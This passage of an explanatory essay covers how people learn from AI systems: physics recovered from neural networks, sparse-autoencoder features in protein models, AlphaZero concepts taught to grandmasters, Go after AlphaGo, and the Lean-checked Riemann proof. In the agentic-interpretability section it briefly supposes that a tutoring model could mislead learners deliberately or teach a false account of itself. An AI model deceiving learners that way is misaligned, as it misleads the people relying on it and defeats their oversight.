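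Other findings were unexpected. According to the standard theory, a particle's charge grows with the cube root of its mass, so a particle eight times as heavy carries twice the charge. The measured exponent ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with the gas pressure. At 0.80, the heavier particle would carry more than five times the charge. The distance over which the plasma screens a charge also varied almost threefold with the size of the particles, although physicists usually assume it depends only on the plasma. To check that their method had not created these effects, the researchers ran it on simulated particles that obeyed the standard rule, and it recovered the masses and charges well. They could not explain the exponents they measured.

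Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025) presents the work as a rare use of AI to discover physical laws, and the research won PNAS's Cozzarelli Prize in May 2026, according to the university. However, Yu and colleagues used the network as a very precise measuring instrument and interpreted the results themselves, without symbolic regression. They fitted the network's force to a formula physicists already knew and drew their conclusions from how the formula's constants behaved and where it failed to fit.

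### Good predictions without a law inside

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well enough must contain the underlying law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted where planets would go next with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet and used symbolic regression to find the law its force predictions followed.

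The resulting laws made no physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance. The search found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the search itself was working. The transformer behaved as if it used several rules that each applied only to some cases, instead of a single law.

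The network failed to learn an inverse-square force partly because of how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not compute the accurate distances it needed to calculate the force.

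Liu and colleagues fixed this by using ordinary coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network still did not learn Newton's law properly when given a hundred past positions. A planet alone with its sun moves in an ellipse, so the network could fit an ellipse to those positions and continue the curve. The numbers that describe the ellipse were easy to read from the network's activations (R² about 0.998), but the force was harder to read (about 0.9).

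With only two past positions, a network can't fit the ellipse. For short, equal time steps, the motion roughly follows

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

so the network has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration. In the version that saw two positions, Liu and colleagues could read off the force with an R² of about 0.999. But the version with a hundred positions predicted the orbits better, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing between the two by prediction error would have picked the one without the force law.

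Training rewards any computation that gives the right outputs on the training data, and there are usually many. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other, so an ellipse always described the orbits in their data well enough. An ellipse would fail for a spacecraft passing between two planets. Tan and colleagues' results show the same thing on a smaller scale. For electric charges, a network with unrestricted messages predicted accelerations slightly better than one limited to two numbers per message (an average error of 18.2 against 19.1), but symbolic regression found the force law only in the limited network.

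This makes it hard to know what to do when the law is unknown. Liu and colleagues chose two past positions because they knew the form of Newton's law, and looked for forces because they knew forces were there. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) proves that a method of this kind finds the true law in the limit of complete measurements, but only if those measurements are enough to rule out every other law. Real measurements are incomplete, so a formula from a network still needs testing on new kinds of cases.

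### Naming the parts of protein and genome models

Much of biology probably can't be described by short formulas, including how to pick out the virus genes in a bacterium's DNA. For models of proteins and genomes, researchers mostly try instead to name the separate things a network responds to. This is difficult because a single activation often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that splits the activations into parts that people can name separately. *PairSAE* (2026) gives the usual form, in which x is the list of activations:

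h = σ(Ex + b)
x̂ = Dh + c

The first line turns the activations x into a longer list h, whose entries are called features. The function σ keeps the features from being negative. The second line uses the features to compute x̂, a reconstruction of the activations. Training adjusts E, D, b and c so that x̂ comes close to x while only a few features are above zero at a time. Each feature then corresponds to one direction in the activations, much like the concept vectors that researchers extract from game-playing systems. People name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

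AI now does some of this naming. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses an autoencoder to turn 2,560 activations of a protein model into 16,384 features, 64 of which are active at each position in a protein. The language model GPT-5 described every feature and sorted the features into categories, placing 2,984 under sites where other molecules bind and 1,189 under catalytic function. A biologist would have struggled to label so many, but some of the labels may be wrong, so someone has to test them.

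Tests so far have given mixed results. Evo 2 is a large model trained on DNA from all domains of life. In *Interpreting Evo 2*, the company Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the model's layers and compared the resulting features with biological annotations. Some features matched the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and one matched prophages, which are viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, Evo 2's features were more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests.

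The prophage feature did less well on a separate benchmark. *LAMBDA* found that it picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. "Prophage" is a useful name for this feature, but predictions based on that name about what the feature does in a new genome would often be wrong.

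Agreement with annotations also doesn't show that the model uses a feature. *From conservation scores to language models* gives a similar warning about attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate parts of its input to each other. In one protein model, up to 63% of the strongest attention links joined amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with the 1.3% expected by chance, but this doesn't prove that the model's predictions depend on the folding.

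Removing a feature is a better test. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to networks trained to solve twelve physics equations and found features that follow shock waves and moving fronts. Removing one of these features changed the network's solution where the shock or front was. Networks that failed to solve their equation lacked these features. This is good evidence about the networks, although the physics was already known.

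Laboratory confirmation is rarer. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports a successful laboratory test of DNA that the model had generated to be open or closed to other molecules in chosen places, but that test did not confirm the named features. The strongest experimental support for most features is indirect, because they match what biologists had already established. For example, *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features for bonds and amino acids already known to help nanobodies, which are small antibodies, withstand heat. It also found features for amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. To confirm the latter, someone would have to change those amino acids and measure the temperature at which the nanobody unfolds.

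Researchers can also strengthen a feature while a model is designing a protein, then make the protein and measure its properties. *Steering generative models for protein design* describes how Boxò and colleagues used features associated with enzyme activity to steer a model towards more active α-amylases, enzymes that break down starch. If the enzymes are more active in the laboratory, the features are useful for design, though people may still not know why they work.

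The features that match no annotation are the most interesting and the hardest to judge. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional patterns in the proteins of plants, animals and fungi held only about 350 in 2025, because finding each one takes slow laboratory work. A feature that matches none of these patterns might be a discovery or an artefact of the autoencoder, and finding out which takes the same laboratory work.

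## Teaching experts the concepts of a system that plays better than they do

The best measurements of whether people can learn things from a machine that no person knew before come from games, for two reasons. First, chess and Go players can check a move in seconds, because the programs that play these games, called engines, evaluate moves far better than any person. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar feature in a protein model needs slow laboratory work to learn what it does. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts every human Go player below 3,900 on the Elo rating scale and the program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Second, players have kept records of their games for centuries, so researchers know fairly well what people could do before the engines arrived.

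### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts nevertheless appeared in the network's activations during training.

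Searching a network for known concepts can't reveal unknown ones, and strong networks probably contain many. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

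Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went looking for the concepts that people lack. They represented a concept as a concept vector, which is a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they took a position and compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with a clearly worse one. If AlphaZero has a reason for its preference, some combination of activations should be higher along the preferred line. So they looked for a list of weights v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

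v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the same for the worse line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose a network had only three activations. Along the preferred line they are (5, 2, 1) and then (6, 1, 3), and along the worse line they are (3, 2, 4) and then (2, 4, 3). The weights (1, 0, 0) work because they give the preferred line a higher weighted sum at both steps, 5 against 3 and then 6 against 2. Neither the second activation nor the third would work alone. With thousands of activations and a single pair of lines, many lists of weights would meet this condition by chance, so the researchers added worse lines that branch off later in the continuation. They also reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

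To test whether each concept could be taught, the researchers showed a second network example positions with AlphaZero's moves and measured whether it then played other positions of the same kind better. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then checked whether each remaining concept's vector fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in grandmasters' games, and dropped 27.1% of those concepts as not new enough. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

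The concepts are "new" only in a limited sense, because grandmasters may know an idea that they seldom play. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), reports that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue their attack on Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers loosely describe the concept as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

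### What four grandmasters learned

Because the concepts were hard to name, Schut and colleagues taught them through examples. They worked with four of the world's strongest grandmasters, all of whom had won a world championship title of some kind. Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles alone, then studied more puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

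Each grandmaster saw between 36 and 48 puzzles over the three phases. The percentages are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, and the counts in brackets assume those test sizes.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

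All the players improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, a gain of 21 percentage points. If every answer were independent, the margin of error would be about 18 points either way. The true margin is wider, because answers from the same player or about the same concept tend to be right or wrong together.

All four players received the lesson, so we don't know how they would have done without it. A control group could have practised on the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves, or studied examples of a concept that had failed the filters. The players might have improved because they had warmed up or because the last puzzles happened to be easier. They might also have noticed that the right answer was rarely the natural attacking move, which would help on this test even if they hadn't understood the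 concept. The lesson also failed to teach one of the concepts.

The study also didn't measure whether the grandmasters remembered the concepts weeks later or won more games. It is good evidence that very strong players can learn something from a few well-chosen examples, but weak evidence of how much they learn. In the main text of the 2025 version, Schut and colleagues write that their results "suggest an improvement", which is fair. In the abstract they go further and say they have shown that the new knowledge can be transferred to grandmasters.

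Explaining the moves in words might have worked better, but words lose detail. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave a language model the best moves for a chess puzzle according to Stockfish, a leading chess engine, along with the opponent's three strongest replies at each turn. The model described the plan in words, and a player then tried to solve the puzzle while able to see the description. The test followed whichever of three replies the player handled worst, because a good plan has to work against more than the expected reply.

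Across 100 puzzles, the descriptions helped, though usually less than the raw list of moves. Concept names alone, such as "fork" (one piece attacking two others), helped little because they identified what to look for but not what to play. Most players in this experiment were language models, and Cui and colleagues caution against relying on them in place of people.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Free engines of similar design followed in 2017, and professionals began to train with them. Players can't consult an engine during a tournament game, so their play shows what they have retained from training and can use on their own.

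In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. Decisions became significantly better after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that were new to the records, and these novel moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues conclude that AI may have led players to explore new moves and so to improve.

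A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but two other Go studies, both summarised in the chess paper *Computers and chess masters*, come closer. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found that the quality of moves was fairly stable until a free engine came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more. The other study, also led by Shin, found that Go players serving in the South Korean army, who had no access to the engine, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. Army life could have held back their play in other ways, but the difference between the two groups and the timing of the wider improvement make it likely that the engine caused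 much of that improvement.

Professionals who play better moves don't necessarily understand the game better. They can memorise an engine's opening and score well for the first thirty moves without knowing why those moves work. Human play was also becoming more like the engines' long before anyone could copy them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis of 300 years of games in which human moves increasingly matched the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise in agreement from 2017.

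Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how complicated the positions were by what they call tension, the degree to which unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They treated each group of stones and each disputed area as a point in a network. They then repeatedly placed an extra stone at random and checked how it changed the engine KataGo's predictions of who would own each part of the board at the end of the game. Two points got a strong link if their predictions tended to change together, whether in favour of the same player or of opposite ones.

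Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, and it grows when many points affect one another at once. If every link has strength 1, tension is 1 for two linked groups, about 1.41 for three groups in a chain, and 2 for three groups that all affect each other.

Tension in professional games stayed roughly flat from 1980 to 2007, rose from around 2008 to a peak in 2016–2019, and remained above its old level through 2026. Ordinary improvement doesn't easily explain the rise, because stronger players today generally have less tension in their games than weaker ones, and beginners have the most because they get into one close fight after another. Cerioli and colleagues therefore attribute the rise to learning from AI, and connect its start with early engines such as Crazy Stone.

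This is plausible for the peak but less so for the first eight years. The engines of 2008 could not beat professionals in even games, so professionals had little reason to imitate them. A change in fashion, or in the mix of tournaments in the archive, could have started the rise. Professionals after 2016 also play slightly closer to the previous move and touch enemy stones more often than earlier professionals did, which seems to reflect, at least partly, a taste for fighting. Whatever the cause, they now take on positions they find hard to handle. In balanced games, their error rates rise steadily through the late middle game, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low.

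### Passing a machine's strategy from person to person

A profession benefits for longer if players can teach one another what they learned from a machine. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this with 1,155 people in a game that none of them had played before. A player makes ten moves through a network of points, and each move wins or loses a fixed amount. Always taking the best immediate reward earns at most 2,000 points, from ten moves worth 200 each. A player who first accepts three losses of 50 points reaches a region where moves earn 400, for a total of up to

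3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

Most people avoid the losses. A small neural network found the better strategy within five minutes, after training on 1,000 different networks.

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. From the second generation on, people saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, copied that player's moves and then tried for themselves. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. Every person faced new networks throughout, so memorising a route did not help.

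Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. People learned it in all 15 populations that started with machines, and kept it to the last generation in 9 of them. In each later generation of these populations, 30% to 50% of people could state the strategy in writing. Some of the rest may have used it without being able to explain it, and others had not learned it.

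The researchers had to tune the task to get this result. In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies on their own and could not learn ones that required long, exact sequences of moves. People could also see who had scored best, and 86.7% chose to learn from the top scorer they were shown. In computer simulations, good strategies died out when they were hard to pass on or when luck obscured who was doing well.

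### Scoring an explanation on unseen positions

Language models can now explain engine moves fluently, which makes it harder to tell whether the idea in an explanation is any good. Suppose the explanation for a strong move is that it leaves Black with a pawn on d6. The pawn may be there but have nothing to do with why White is better. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tests for this by checking whether the idea, or motif, also separates good from bad among positions that the model was not given.

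They start from a position where the best move keeps a modest advantage and a weaker one loses it. Stockfish plays on from both moves to produce many later positions. The positives follow the best move and keep the advantage, and the negatives follow the weaker move. A third group, the nearby negatives, starts along the same line as the positives, but the stronger side then makes a mistake and loses the advantage. These positions look much like the positives, so they expose motifs that depend on an irrelevant detail.

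The researchers give the model four positives and four negatives, and it writes its motif as a short program that returns true or false for any position. They run the program on 24 new positions, 8 from each of three groups. It should return true for the positives and false for the other two groups. The motif's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The counts of correct answers below are invented.

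| Motif | Positives | Negatives | Nearby negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black has a pawn on d6 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| Black's king has few safe squares | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |

The first motif fails almost completely when the pawn is there but the advantage has gone. The lowest accuracy shows this failure, whereas accuracy over all 24 positions makes the two motifs look fairly similar, at 67% for the first and 79% for the second.

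When Press and Golubev simply asked eight language models for motifs, the models' average scores over 100 starting positions were very low. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored lowest, at 0.031. One of its motifs checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5.

The researchers' own method, BinProp, makes the model find general ideas first. The model proposes a motif, and a program counts how often it holds in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, being ahead in material holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the two percentages differ by more than one point and the motif doesn't largely repeat a better one. After 100 rounds, it explains a move using the motifs that fit that move best. Fable 5's score rose to 0.296, the highest of the eight models, and every other model improved too.

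Even 0.296 is below the roughly 0.35 that a coin toss for each position would average. The score is the lowest of three accuracies, and when all three are near one half, the lowest is usually about a third. Real motifs can do worse because they tend to give the same answer for a whole group of similar boards, and one group of wrong answers brings the score to zero. The score is useful for comparing methods, but 0.296 is not the share of explanations that are right.

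Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled chess players to choose between pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. The players preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. On questions where everyone agreed, the figure was 74.6%, but the interval was even wider.

Neither result shows whether people learn from the explanations, because the score comes from testing a program on new positions and the players only said which explanation they liked. A motif that generalises well can still be hard to learn. Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several ideas, and one of them can apply to a position because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced pawn or an attack on the king. A test of learning would have to teach players a few motifs, take the text away and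 give them new positions. A high score also doesn't show that the engine itself used the idea, as Press and Golubev acknowledge.

### Tutors that model the learner, and new words

In Schut's study, AlphaZero could not answer the grandmasters' questions or detect what had confused them. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose what they call agentic interpretability, in which a language model converses with the learner, tracks what the learner knows and offers help without waiting for a question. The learner also develops an understanding of how the model works.

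One example is an imaginary version of AlphaZero that can talk. It notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, chooses puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone, and introduces a new concept in small steps. One could test the player by asking which new positions involve the concept, or by checking whether the player's Elo rating rises.

Kim and colleagues have not run this as an experiment, and they name several difficulties. A model may lack accurate information about why it behaves as it does, so it could teach a false account of itself. It could also mislead the learner deliberately, and they recommend inspecting the network directly when the stakes are high. Results are also hard to reproduce because every conversation goes differently. They propose using language models as stand-in learners during development, though Hong and Roth's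 results with AI judges suggest that this could easily push a tutor's development in the wrong direction.

To explain its concepts in language, AlphaZero would also need names for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for inventing new words. If researchers label part of a network "sentiment", they will tend to assume it matches the human concept, whereas an unfamiliar word reminds them that it may not. A word is also easier to use than a repeated description, and it can be combined with other words to name new concepts, as "house" is in "houseboat".

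Hewitt and colleagues added new words to the language model Gemma by training only the list of numbers that represents each word. One stood for what Gemma rates as a good answer. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When they used it to ask for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give one, which suggests that it rates refusals as bad answers.

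A person could learn something about Gemma from this, but nobody tested whether people did. Hewitt and colleagues concede that having a word for a concept is different from understanding it. They also write that Schut's team successfully taught AlphaZero's concepts to the grandmasters, but a study of four players without a control group can't establish that.

### Fields without a clear winner

Some of these methods should work wherever a machine can answer new questions on demand. A physician could study a diagnostic model's decisions on selected patients and then predict its decision on others. Schut's first filter, which keeps only what a second network can learn, doesn't depend on chess either. Where a system's behaviour follows a short law, symbolic regression may give people a formula they can use directly, without having to infer the idea from examples.

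Showing that a concept is worth learning is much harder. An engine can evaluate 200,000 chess positions, but a hospital may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked. Suppose a machine finds a rule that raises the recovery rate from 70% to 75%. A trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably, so a physician who tried the rule on a few dozen patients could not tell whether it helped. Good strategies disappeared from Brinkmann's simulations under such noisy conditions.

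Some discoveries may also be too complicated to pass on. Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can but has not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

Agreement with AlphaZero was a reasonable measure of what the grandmasters had learned because AlphaZero's wins had already shown that its moves were better than theirs. In mathematics, Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether one correct idea is better than another. A student could learn to predict which lemma a system will try next, and a teacher would still have to decide whether the habit is a good one. Where people disagree about the goal itself, as in sentencing or economic policy, agreement with the machine shows only that the learner can reproduce its judgements, including the bad ones.

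## Turning an AI-written proof into one people can follow

In 2026 mathematicians received many proofs that computers had checked and no person had read. The most famous proved the Riemann hypothesis. People began trying to understand it within hours and published their attempts as they went.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value only for some s, but mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers in a standard way. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann thought it very probable that all the other zeros have real part 1/2, which would put them on a single vertical line. Their positions determine how evenly the primes are spread. The generalized hypothesis is the same claim about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, which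 describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of both hypotheses that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The release consisted of a four-page announcement and 175,187 Lean files, with no readable paper. By that evening, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that all the files compiled and that two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof.

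The people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved matches Mathlib's statement exactly. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. A bug in one checker could let a false step through, but the others are unlikely to all share it. Sutherland ran the checks with an AI coding agent, but this matters little because the checkers are ordinary programs that give the same answer whoever starts them.

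The certificate left everyone as puzzled as before. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proofs at Imperial College London, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge said that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, a number that soon reached the headlines. Seventeen million lines divided by 250,000 pages is 68 lines a page, so the figure is roughly the length of the Lean files printed out, not the amount anyone has to read. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which would fill about 1,100 pages at 68 lines a page.

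### Tao's five stages

Three months earlier, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) had described what has to happen to a proof after someone finds it. Tao starts from the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible and asks what goes wrong if people pursue it too hard. They produce wrong solutions, so the goal has to include verification. Then they produce correct proofs that nobody understands, so it has to include clear writing. But a clearly written paper adds little to its field if no other mathematician absorbs it. Continuing this way, Tao arrives at five stages.

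| Stage | What people have to do | The Riemann proof in its first two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Find a proof | Released on 20 November |
| Verification | Confirm that it is correct | Certified on 21 November |
| Exposition | Write an account others can follow | Several partial drafts |
| Publication | Referee it, accept it and start to use it | First lectures and a first extension |
| Canonicalization | Find the right proof and put it in the textbooks | Probably years away |

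Canonicalization means restating a result in its natural generality, replacing its first proof with its best one and connecting it to related results. Tao considers it the most valuable stage and the one AI can speed up least, because it depends on broad agreement among people. He wants mathematicians to give less prestige to generating proofs and more to the later stages, which he calls proof digestion. When he wrote, a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős had dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for. Some submitters said they were not qualified to check the proofs themselves.

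Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed". The grammar is nearly flawless, but the text often explains trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. There is some evidence that this has already improved. Tao describes a project called First Proof, in which experts refereed four AI systems' solutions to ten unpublished research problems for both correctness and writing. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. However, this counts the best of four attempts at each problem, there were very few problems, and a referee's approval doesn't show that other readers would learn anything.

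Tao also thinks that better writing could make matters worse. A person writing up a proof usually leaves traces of the difficult parts, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a sudden change of notation. Tao calls these traces natural friction, and readers can use them to see where to slow down. An AI system that polishes every paragraph equally removes them along with the typing errors, and leaves a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". The one-line identity for sums of two squares has the same problem, since nothing on the page marks it as the step that needed an idea.

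As evidence, Tao offers a page from a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, covered in Tao's frustrated notes. He struggled through such papers, came to understand how Bourgain thought, and eventually sought them out. But this is one exceptional reader's recollection, and other students may have given up on Bourgain. The two kinds of friction also need not occur together. An AI translator could write clearly and still mark the steps that took the most attempts, if it had an accurate record of the attempts. OpenAI released shortened reasoning records with some of its October proofs, although Tao finds current AI tools quite opaque about how they solve problems.

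### Taking the Riemann proof apart

Someone who wants to digest a proof like Alpöge's can confirm the statement, shorten the proof, find the lemmas the argument depends on, separate new techniques from known ones, relate the proof to the existing literature, and lecture on it. Different groups have worked on most of these steps at once.

The statement is the easiest place to start, because it takes up only twenty-odd lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* is an interactive page that goes through them clause by clause and lets readers see what each clause excludes. For example, one clause excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which do not lie on the line and would make the statement false. For some of the L-functions, the statement covers only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Changing this to "at least 0" would let in a column of zeros with real part 0, which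 would also make the statement false.

A reader can learn from this what the theorem means, but not why it is true. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers do learn it. A transfer test would be easy to write. Researchers could take the page away, change a clause that readers had not seen changed, and ask them whether the new statement is true.

Sernau's group quickly shortened the proof, producing a compact edition of 76,000 lines and a readable edition of 300,000, with a reading guide. A day later, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported that the compact edition had passed every check and proved the same five theorems as the original. More than 99% of the original lines were therefore unnecessary. But the readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so past some point cutting a proof makes it harder to follow.

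To find the main lemmas in a proof, one can replace a lemma's proof with an assumption and have Lean check that the theorem still follows. If it does, Lean has verified the rest of the proof, and a reader can concentrate on that lemma. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), does this with a single estimate about primes, and Lean confirms that the hypothesis follows from the estimate.

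That half of the proof can be sketched without much background. Subtracting the smooth approximation from a suitably weighted count of the primes up to x leaves a sum of waves, one for each pair of zeros. A zero with real part β produces a wave whose height grows like x to the power β. If every zero is on the line, no wave grows faster than the square root of x.

Suppose one zero had real part 0.6, so that its wave grew like x^0.6, rising above zero and falling below it in turn. The estimate says that, for any small positive number ε, a certain combination of these prime sums satisfies

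combined sum ≤ x^(1/2 + 9ε)

for every x between Y and Y^1.5, where Y can be as large as one likes. With ε = 0.01 the ceiling is x^0.59. For large enough x, the crests of the wave would rise above the ceiling, so there can be no such zero. The same reasoning excludes any real part above 1/2 if ε is small enough. By a symmetry of the zeta function, each of these zeros to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, so none can be on the left either. A full argument also has to make sure that other waves do not cancel the crests, which takes more analysis, but of a kind that specialists understand well.

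The hard part is proving the ceiling. The atlas lists the tools, including chains of about √x theta lifts (operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another) and bounds from Iwasawa theory, a branch of algebraic number theory. Someone who has followed the sketch can explain why the ceiling is enough, but not why it holds.

Rubinstein's own guide to the proof stops at much the same place. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, publishing 164 pages the day after Alpöge's release and 265 pages the day after that. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so readers still have to trust the Lean files for those. McBurnett also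 mentions a 73-page account that Jimmie Adriazola produced with Claude, which identifies exactly which steps it assumes without proof. Because both accounts show their gaps, they are more useful than a smoother one that hid them.

Mathematicians have only begun to separate what is new in the proof from what was already known. Rubinstein's guide lists the published results that the Lean files use, and there are evidently many. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. So far, mathematicians are much better able to say where the difficulty lies than what idea overcomes it. Alpöge himself thinks the real lesson is that the field still lacks the right concepts.

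Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof. By then the company Axiom had extended the method to further families of number systems, conditional on three published theorems. But a company that works with AI agents can extend a method without any of its staff understanding it, so the lecture may be better evidence that people understand the proof.

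### The human proof announced the same day

Hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's proof of the generalized hypothesis in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Masullo had written the proof without AI. Vakil explained that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it closely for months and that it looked good so far. The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing before announcing anything.

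Readers using AI models found problems in the 940-page draft within about eight hours. About ninety people then worked with coding agents to translate it into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many of these may be fixable slips, but the group also showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Unless the draft proves that step independently, the other pages bring the reader no closer to a proof, because assuming the step amounts to assuming the hypothesis.

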